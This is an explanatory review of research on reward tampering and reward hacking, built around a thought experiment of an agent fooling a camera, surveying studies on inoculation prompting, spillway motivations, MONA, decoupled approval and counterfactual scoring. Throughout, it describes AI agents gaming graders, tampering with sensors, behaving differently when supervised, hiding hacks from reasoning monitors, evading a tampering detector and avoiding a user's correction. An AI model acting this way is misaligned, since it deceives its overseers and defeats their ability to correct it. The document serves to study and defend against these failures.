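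After training on the observed reward, the two largest Qwen2.5 models tested had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. Before training, models of all four sizes did badly on both measures and showed no such gap, so the training produced it.

Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models found the back-and-forth trick immediately and never tried a full lap, so no update could strengthen lap-completing behaviour. A second check added late in training has the same problem.

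How far training on some exploits carries over to others also depends on the model. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 other types. When prompted for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. GPT-OSS was therefore more inclined to use new exploits, even though the two models were about equally good at finding them. This fits with Højmark and colleagues' finding that learning to cheat made some models more responsive to what they believed the grader wanted.

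Designers who correct the recorded reward avoid much of this risk, because the update doesn't strengthen an exploit that earns 0. The patched problems in *Shallow Beliefs* support this only in part, because patching removes the exploit instead of leaving it in place with no reward. The correction must also cover an agent that does the task and exploits the sensor at the same time, as Egashira and colleagues' models did.

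### When a fault draws attention to the sensor

Anything that makes an agent more likely to try tampering could make it learn to tamper faster. EleutherAI saw signs of this in reinforcement learning, where Qwen 3 models learned to exploit faulty graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

Jose and Stastny saw something similar when they first trained models on about 56,000 invented documents about reward hacking. In nearly every run, the model then learned to cheat after 10 to 15 training steps, faster and more reliably than without the documents. But the documents both described the exploits and presented them as acceptable, so the result can't show how much of the change came from attention alone.

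Neither study showed the model a sensor failing. A direct test would train two groups of agents with the same corrected rewards, let only one group see the faults, and then give both a new way to tamper. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Some agents don't need such a hint to find an exploit. Another gridworld, Tomato Watering, gives reward for tomatoes that appear to be watered, and the agent can cause a sensor fault by using a bucket that makes them all appear watered. With no training on the game and no description of its aim, GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, which Çağatan and Zhao consider consistent with exploiting the bucket. If an exploit is that easy to find, a deliberate fault teaches the agent little about tampering.

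Attention to the sensor can also be useful while the reward is correct. An agent that tries the photograph and gets 0 reward learns that this trick doesn't work, which it wouldn't learn if it never thought of trying it. The danger comes later, if the correction stops or fails and the agent remembers that sensors can be fooled.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests in an appendix that developers occasionally change the reward signal, for example by inverting it, and tell the model about the change in a part of the prompt reserved for true statements. This is meant to weed out exploits that have become automatic by making the model think about reward before acting.

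This comes close to training with announced sensor faults, but it would teach an agent meant to pursue the apricot to pursue reward instead. If the designers announce that an empty plate will earn 1 and an apricot 0, and then record those rewards, the agent earns the most by choosing the empty plate. An agent that fetched the apricot anyway would receive 0, and the updates would weaken the behaviour the designers wanted. The proposal makes sense only as part of a larger plan, described below, in which developers accept some reward-seeking and try to control it.

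### When a penalty has gaps

Suppose the second check detects photographs in front of the lens but not changes to the image inside the camera's software. Placing an apricot succeeds 80% of the time, and altering the image succeeds 95% of the time. Recording 0 for photographs removes the agent's reason to use them, but altering the image still earns more than placing an apricot, so the agent has a reason to find that exploit.

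The Absent Supervisor gridworld has a gap of this kind. A shortcut to the goal crosses a penalty tile. The agent's reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, which the agent can see, but the hidden score always includes it. Before any training on the game, all four large models tested took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present.

After training on the observed reward, most of the 7-billion-parameter runs had an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao treat these as the same failure, but the larger model seems to have learned to behave differently under supervision. In the original game, the goal is worth 50, each step costs 1 and the penalty is 30. If the new version keeps these values, an agent that always took the shortcut would have a hidden score below 20, so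 the larger model must sometimes have gone the long way round. The gap of 15 between its two scores is half the penalty, which means that it took the shortcut unsupervised in about half of all episodes.

When the supervisor was present half the time, the larger model always took the shortcut while unsupervised and often avoided it while supervised. The smaller model's scores are consistent with taking it every time. This is an inference from averages, and the researchers stopped training the larger model before it had settled, but it is what one would expect when a penalty applies only under supervision.

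Çağatan and Zhao also tried prompting the models to explore, giving them a longer memory of past moves, and assigning finer-grained credit to individual steps. None of these standard remedies stopped the models from settling on the shortcut in this game.

Google reported a different kind of gap in October 2026, from a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It was a small run that wasn't part of any production model. Over the course of training:

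| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (0.364 × 1.26 / 0.112 ≈ 4.1), while hacks that the model mentioned became only about 10% rarer. So most of the fall in hacking-related words didn't come from a fall in hacking.

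In a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. This is good evidence that the pressure made the model write less about its hacks, but weaker evidence that it made the model hack more, because the quoted passage compares only mentions in the two runs. The pressure also acted on words rather than on sensor tampering, so the result is an analogy for what a partial check might do.

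Later training can also leave some misbehaviour in place. After MacDiarmid and colleagues' models had learned to cheat, ordinary safety training made them behave well in conversations. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional misalignment* that up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained on some tests where the models carried out tasks.

Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar split by training GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples contained insecure code that nobody had asked for and the rest were harmless. The model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt told it to format its answer as Python, the rate was 22.3%, although the questions still had nothing to do with code. The model had learned one way of behaving for situations that resembled the bad examples and another for everything else. The training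 involved no penalty, and the model wasn't necessarily hiding anything.

Designers who correct the rewards for only some kinds of sensor fault could get the same result. Their agent might behave well when a photograph covers the lens, because those episodes had correct rewards, but still exploit a fault in the wiring.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit what a model learns from an exploit without removing the exploit. During training, developers add a statement to the prompt saying that the exploit is permitted. One of Jose and Stastny's prompts includes the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer means going against what its developers want. The developers later remove the statement and hope that the model has not become generally disobedient or deceptive.

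MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that cheated with permission had misalignment scores very close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, and their model's average rate of misalignment was highest with the prompt that asked it to hack. But misalignment was rare in most of their tests, and in a comment Golechha, Black and Bloom agree that the uncertainty is too large to conclude much.

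The method leaves the cheating itself in place. Redwood Research lists several cases in which models trained with such prompts kept cheating after the prompt was removed. It suggests that the protection might fade because the prompt always recommends the exploit, so a model can do equally well by ignoring the prompt and exploiting every time. Its cheating then no longer depends on having permission.

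The permission can also become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those answers. They then repeated the training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the new models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly all did when given the training prompt. Some also did when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

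This problem seems to shrink when a model trains on its own answers and when the training examples include written reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. When given that prompt again, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on full reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually has both features, which may be why inoculation worked better for MacDiarmid and colleagues. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself.

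Designers could inoculate the apricot agent by posting a notice on the wall during uncorrected faults, reading, "The camera is being tested, and pictures are allowed." Afterwards, the agent might place apricots in a room with no notice but use pictures in a room with any notice about the camera, even one that forbids pictures. Designers would therefore need to test it in both kinds of room. Tampering without a notice would be more informative, because the agent could not have been following the permission. *Fitness-Seekers* recommends this kind of test for language models trained with inoculation prompts.

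Inoculation makes less sense when the designers correct the reward. If the notice allows pictures but a picture earns 0, the agent learns that notices are unreliable.

### Channelling reward-seeking into a safer form

Redwood Research also proposes that, before reinforcement learning starts, developers give the model a mild wish to score well on the current task. Redwood calls this a spillway motivation, after the channel that releases excess water from a dam. If a flawed grader later rewards cheating, the update should strengthen this wish instead of something worse, such as a desire for long-term power.

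The proposed wish concerns only the current task. It depends on what the developers say the scoring rule is, not on a stored number, much as a student might take pride in meeting the teacher's standards even if the teacher records the wrong grade. It is also easy to satisfy. During deployment, the developers truthfully tell the model that it will receive the maximum score as long as it does nothing dangerous. The wish then gives the model no reason to cheat, so its other motives guide its behavior.

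In the apricot room, the designers would tell the agent that it already has full marks. An agent with this motivation and some remaining wish to be helpful would fetch the apricot. The designers could check this with a test episode that leaves a photograph within reach. If the agent used the photograph anyway, either it didn't believe what it was told or its cheating had become automatic.

One of the main ways the plan could fail is automatic cheating, where a model learns to use a particular exploit whenever it sees a certain kind of test, regardless of how this affects its score. Promising the model a high score would then not change its behaviour. The proposal therefore includes announced changes to the reward, which would penalise a model that kept using an exploit that no longer raised its reward.

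Redwood Research acknowledges that the plan has other drawbacks. A model that finds score-seeking acceptable may cheat earlier and more often in training. Score-seeking might displace the helpful motives that are supposed to take over, or the model might work hard only when there is a score to gain. The model could also be better at planning to deceive its developers than one with a collection of automatic tricks. Redwood Research presents the idea as a backup for when better methods fail, and had no experimental results when it published the proposal.

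*Shallow Beliefs* gives a reason for caution about one suggested way to create a spillway motivation, which is to train the model on invented documents. Jose and Stastny used such documents to try to convince their model that reward hacking was acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model seemed convinced, defending the idea in debates and approving of its own cheating. Yet the documents made the outcome worse. After the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

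The same researchers had more success creating a new association. They trained another copy on documents that described reward hackers as judging ethical questions by consequences. After this copy learned to cheat, it judged by consequences more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. The researchers conclude that documents can create a link between two ideas more easily than break an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

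A spillway motivation requires some of each. The wish to score well on one task could be a new idea, but the model would also have to stop associating cheating with worse motives. The study shows that a model's stated attitude to cheating doesn't reliably predict what it will learn from cheating, but this doesn't refute the proposal. The study covers one model and one set of tasks, and Jose and Stastny note that companies train on far more material about a model's intended character than the study used.

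### Keeping test episodes out of the updates

Because test episodes don't update the agent, designers can introduce faults during testing without directly teaching the agent to exploit those faults or hide its exploits. But they have to make sure the agent doesn't carry notes or memories from the test into later training.

This protection disappears if the designers use the results to decide what to train next. Suppose an agent fails a test, the designers adjust the training, and they repeat this until an agent passes. The test has then influenced which agent they end up with, even though no test episode was used in a training update.

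In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research argues that training against an agent that failed an honest test could make matters worse. The agent may learn to distrust the offers made in such tests while still wanting reward, or training may produce an agent that seeks influence in deployment instead. Either agent would pass the test that the original agent failed.

A simple calculation shows where the argument needs more than selection. Suppose training produces agents with the intended goal 50% of the time, noticeable reward-seekers 45% of the time, and agents with a concealed goal 5% of the time. A test catches every noticeable reward-seeker and nothing else. The designers can either replace each agent that fails with a new one trained from scratch, or retrain it. Suppose retraining gives half of the failed agents the intended goal and teaches the other half to conceal their goal.

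| | Intended goal | Noticeable reward-seeker | Concealed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| After discarding the failures | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| After retraining the failures | 72.5% | 0% | 27.5% |

Discarding the agents that fail the test leaves the ratio of intended to concealed goals at 10 to 1, because agents with either kind of goal pass at the same rate. An agent that passes is much more likely than an untested one to have the intended goal. Retraining the agents that fail also raises the share with the intended goal, but it creates new concealed goals.

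Discarding agents that fail the test helps much less if training rarely produces the intended goal. If 1% of agents have the intended goal, 94% have a noticeable unintended goal and 5% have a concealed one, then 83% of the agents that pass have a concealed goal. Redwood Research warns of a similar problem, in which developers who avoid overfitting to their tests may keep detecting misalignment. They then have to choose between using an agent they know is misaligned, training against the warning signs, and falling behind their competitors.

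The argument therefore assumes that flawed training often produces agents with some version of a wish to be selected, that developers keep changing the training until the signs disappear, and that those changes hide the wish more often than they remove it. Redwood Research considers the first assumption plausible but far from certain. The second depends on competition, since according to the essay, developers could avoid overfitting to their tests fairly easily without a race. The third has the least evidence. In the Gemini run, training suppressed the signs of a behaviour without removing it, but nobody has shown a noticeable reward-seeker turning into an agent with a different, better-hidden goal.

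The essay's practical advice is to keep some high-quality checks out of training and use them only for evaluation. This conflicts with using second checks to correct the recorded reward. If the designers use every check to correct the reward, they get the best training signal but have nothing left to reveal an agent that has learned to satisfy the checks. They could instead correct the reward with the scale and a human inspector, and save the chemical test for agents that have finished training.

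Even then, Redwood Research warns, a change to training can give an agent a general tendency to avoid notice, and such an agent might behave well even on a check that is new to it. When a new training method improves the results, designers need to find out why. For instance, if they had stopped using visible faults, they could bring back a few in test episodes, along with some that look different from any the agent has seen. An agent that behaves well only with the familiar faults has probably learned to recognise them.

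## Scoring that the agent cannot influence

A penalty deters only tampering that someone detects. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compute the training score so that even undetected tampering earns nothing extra. With such a score, designers could let sensors fail during training, and even let the agent cause the failures, without rewarding tampering.

### Which incentives a training objective creates

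*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares such designs using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision, a diamond for a quantity the agent maximises, and a circle for anything else. Solid arrows show what affects what. Dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides.

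The apricot agent's action can affect its reward by three paths:

- action → plate → camera image → reward (it fetches an apricot)
- action → camera image → reward (it holds up a photograph)
- action → reward program → reward (it rewrites the program that turns the image into a number)

An agent has an incentive to influence something only if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Even with such a path, the agent may have no incentive. For example, it gains nothing by rewriting a scoring program that already gives full marks for everything.

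Everitt and colleagues use the term "reward-function tampering" for rewriting the program or interfering with the feedback that people use to update it. Holding up a photograph is input tampering, because the program still works but receives misleading information, and this problem needs a different remedy.

### Judging the future by the current reward program

Current-reward-function optimisation is a remedy for rewriting. The agent needs a copy of its reward program and a model that predicts what its actions will lead to. At step k, it scores every future state s with the program as it stands now, θₖ, instead of the program that will be running by then:

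ordinary score: R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

score by the current program: R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

Rewriting the program no longer raises the score, because the new version plays no part in the calculation.

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program starts out rewarding rocks. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the program, or stand on tiles that change what the program rewards. An ordinary agent makes the program reward both objects, and it collects both.

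An agent that plans with the current program has no reason to do this, but it may have a reason to keep the program as it is. If it predicts that a correction would make it collect diamonds later, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as though the current program would govern all its later actions. This agent neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and it collects diamonds as intended.

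The argument assumes that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the program, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

None of this helps with the photograph, which earns full marks from the current program too. In a second version of the game, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to its camera lens. One remedy is to score the agent's beliefs about the room instead of the image, since an agent that has taped up a picture can still know that no diamond is there. This works only if the reward program interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal where the real diamonds are.

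*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging changes by current values into a practical training method. The agent keeps a learned estimate of how much reward its behaviour will earn. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies with the current estimate and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

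They tested this on four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. In one robot task, hard contact at speed overloaded a motion sensor and gave the robot a bonus. The ordinary learners exploited such faults, while the new method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Discarding suspicious experiences worked better than giving them a large negative reward. The penalties also discouraged the copies from exploiting the fault, which made later exploits harder to recognise.

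The method needs starting data free of tampering, and without such data it did no better than the ordinary learner. In the simplest gridworld, 300 training steps in a version with no exploit provided enough for all ten runs. Input tampering remained difficult. In Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method worked only when the researchers supplied a model of the game that the bucket couldn't affect.

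### Scoring a different action from the one taken

Decoupled approval, an earlier design, breaks the link between an action and the corruption it causes. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its later consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other. The update uses the REINFORCE formula, but replaces the action carried out with the rated action, and the reward with that action's recorded rating, which includes any corruption.

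Suppose the apricot agent can fetch an apricot, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper with the recording device, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 5 to the rating the device records at that step. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action carried out | Recorded rating of fetching | Recorded rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches an apricot | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers | 6 | 5 |
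| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

In ordinary training, the supervisor rates the action the agent carried out. Fetching earns 1 and tampering earns 5, so training favours tampering. With decoupling, fetching averages 1 more than tampering, which is the true difference. The agent still tampers half the time at first, but this raises both averages equally. If the agent tampers with probability q, the averages are 1 + 5q for fetching and 5q for tampering, so the difference is always 1.

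The crucial assumption is that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. If tampering adds 5 only to ratings of tampering, fetching averages 1 and tampering averages 5q, where q is the probability that the agent tampers. Training then favours tampering if q exceeds 20% and fetching the apricot if q is lower, so decoupling may protect an agent that rarely tampers to begin with.

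### Rewards made of movable blocks

The experiments took place in a 3D simulation that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe in *REALab*. The simulation stores feedback in physical objects that the agent can move, such as a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings too. The researchers measure tampering by comparing the number written with the number read. This comparison can't show whether the agent moved a block on purpose or bumped into it.

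Uesato and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in this world. They counted an episode as tampering if the two numbers ever differed by more than 10.

| Feedback used in training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
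| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with incorruptible rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a reasonable estimate of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval matched this rate when used with a policy gradient. But most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from switching to approval, which the agents maximised one step at a time. Agents rated on their own actions collected apples as intended until they came close to a block, and then they moved it.

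The detector caught every episode with tampering when the researchers tested it on an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

The ratings came from a network trained on incorruptible rewards, so the experiment shows how well decoupling can work with accurate ratings, but not how well it would work with a human supervisor's mistakes.

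### Learning a goal without steering the lesson

Agents that learn their goal while they act have another way to tamper. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. This learning process is riggable, because the agent's actions change which goal it should expect to learn.

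If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one just reveals a fact. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable, because the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change.

A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it earns reward for a black win when it plays white and for a white win when it plays black. The chance that it will earn reward for a white win is still one half, but it now earns reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

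A random fault schedule could have the same weakness. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the apricot room contains a photograph. The designers plan to inspect the plate when the photograph is present and rely on the camera otherwise. As before, fetching an apricot succeeds 80% of the time and the photograph fools the camera 95% of the time. If the agent can reverse the inspection plan before the toss, the designers will never inspect an episode with a photograph. They will still inspect half of all episodes, so counting inspections alone won't reveal the change. The agent's average reward will rise from 0.80 to 0.875.

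Armstrong and colleagues address this by using the goal that the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. For example, designers could tell an agent to maximise whatever reward they would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but this doesn't change what the designers would have written.

The remedy was tested in a gridworld where the parents' answers were independent and the mother's answer was correct by definition. The ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and its true reward averaged 2.45. The counterfactual agent asked the mother, and its true reward averaged 5.0.

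*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies similar reasoning to chosen parts of the environment. For a sensor, this would be a form of the counterfactual scoring described earlier. The training program would score each action as if a default action, such as doing nothing, had determined the sensor's state.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide in advance which evidence will count and how. This makes mistakes in those rules harder to correct later.

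### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The main test of these ideas with language models comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training maximises only:

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

In MONA, an overseer judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that follow it, which gives the agent a reason to prepare for tampering that will raise its reward later. MONA removes this incentive, but not the incentive to tamper when a single step is enough.

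The sensor-tampering test, Camera Dropbox, is a small gridworld. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so MONA gives the agent no reason to do it unless the overseer approves.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that agents given ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. Agents trained with MONA did this in 0% of episodes and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

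The approval in that comparison was ideal because the researchers computed it from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with classifiers that learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to tampering. The best run had no tampering, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may have learned too little to tamper.

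In one of the language-model tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, so it was building its own reward sensor. An automatic grader scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then bad programs that passed them. With MONA, its recorded reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The two methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the reward for the program also influenced the update for the tests.

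In another test, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to approve the loan based on the rewritten text. The researchers made nationality perfectly predict the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

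MONA depends on approval that doesn't use the action's actual outcome. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen model finished the task, the model again learned to hide nationality in its tone. This is a problem for second checks, which often examine outcomes. A person who inspects the plate at the end can safely determine the reward for the last step, but if that verdict also rewards earlier steps, the agent again has an incentive to use them to prepare a deception.

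MONA also lowers performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, but think much more capable ones may need it.

### Fitting a fault schedule to each design

These designs treat a fault differently depending on who causes it. Suppose the plate is empty, and either the designers or the agent cover the lens with a photograph of an apricot:

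| Design | The designers cover the lens | The agent covers the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward program | Every action earns 1 | Every action earns 1, unless the program scores the agent's beliefs |
| Sensor state after a default action | Every action earns 1, because the lens would have been covered anyway | Leaving the plate empty earns 0 |
| Decoupled approval | A supervisor who relies on the camera sees no need to fetch an apricot | The supervisor makes the same mistake |
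| MONA | An overseer who relies on the camera sees no need to fetch an apricot | Covering the lens pays only if it brings reward or approval in the same step |

When the designers cause the fault, they still need a second check, such as an overseer who looks at the plate directly. Decoupled approval can work without a check if the fault, whoever causes it, adds the same constant to every recorded rating. A covered lens does not add a constant, because it makes fetching an apricot look worse and doing nothing look better.

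Opryshko and colleagues' method would need to collect its starting data before the first fault. It should then discard many of the misleading rewards, so the agent would learn little from uncorrected faults. But it could also discard corrections. If the estimate based on the starting data assigns a high value to the camera image, the method might treat a corrected reward of 0 for a convincing image as a change for the worse. The same problem arises with the agent that avoids the user to keep collecting rocks.

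The agent's influence also depends on when the designers choose the faults. If they set the schedule before an episode and keep it out of the agent's reach, the agent can't change it. If they choose faults during the episode in response to the agent's behaviour, ordinary training gives the agent a reason to steer their choice. MONA removes that reason when the effect of steering comes in later steps. Choosing faults between episodes, as the regret-based methods do, is safer because training doesn't usually credit an action with rewards from later episodes. An agent that already cares about later episodes could still try to influence the choice.

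### From incentives to goals

All these designs change what training rewards, but none guarantees what the trained agent will pursue. Everitt and colleagues describe their focus as "solely on outer alignment", meaning whether the training objective is right, not whether the agent adopts it. Uesato and colleagues prove results about updates and where learning converges, but leave open how an agent will generalise. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model trained with MONA may still tamper over several steps if it acquired the tendency some other way.

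A theorem by Ward and colleagues helps explain the gap. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, a causal path must lead from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. Removing the path through the camera from the training objective therefore rules out intentional tampering only if the agent values what the objective rewards. An agent that values the camera reading still has a reason to tamper with the camera.

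The experiments do provide some evidence about the trained agents' behaviour. Changing the nationality on a loan application showed what the model's decisions depended on, but not what its goal was. Opryshko and colleagues come closest to addressing goals, because their method works only if the learned estimate assigns value to the right thing. Their starting data for the Absent Supervisor game always included a supervisor, so the estimate could have learned to penalise the shortcut only when a supervisor was present. It still penalised the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, although the data did not require this.

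None of these studies tested a trained agent on a kind of fault it had not encountered in training. If an agent tampered in such a test even though its training had never rewarded tampering, the tendency must have come from elsewhere, such as pretraining or how it generalised from the task.
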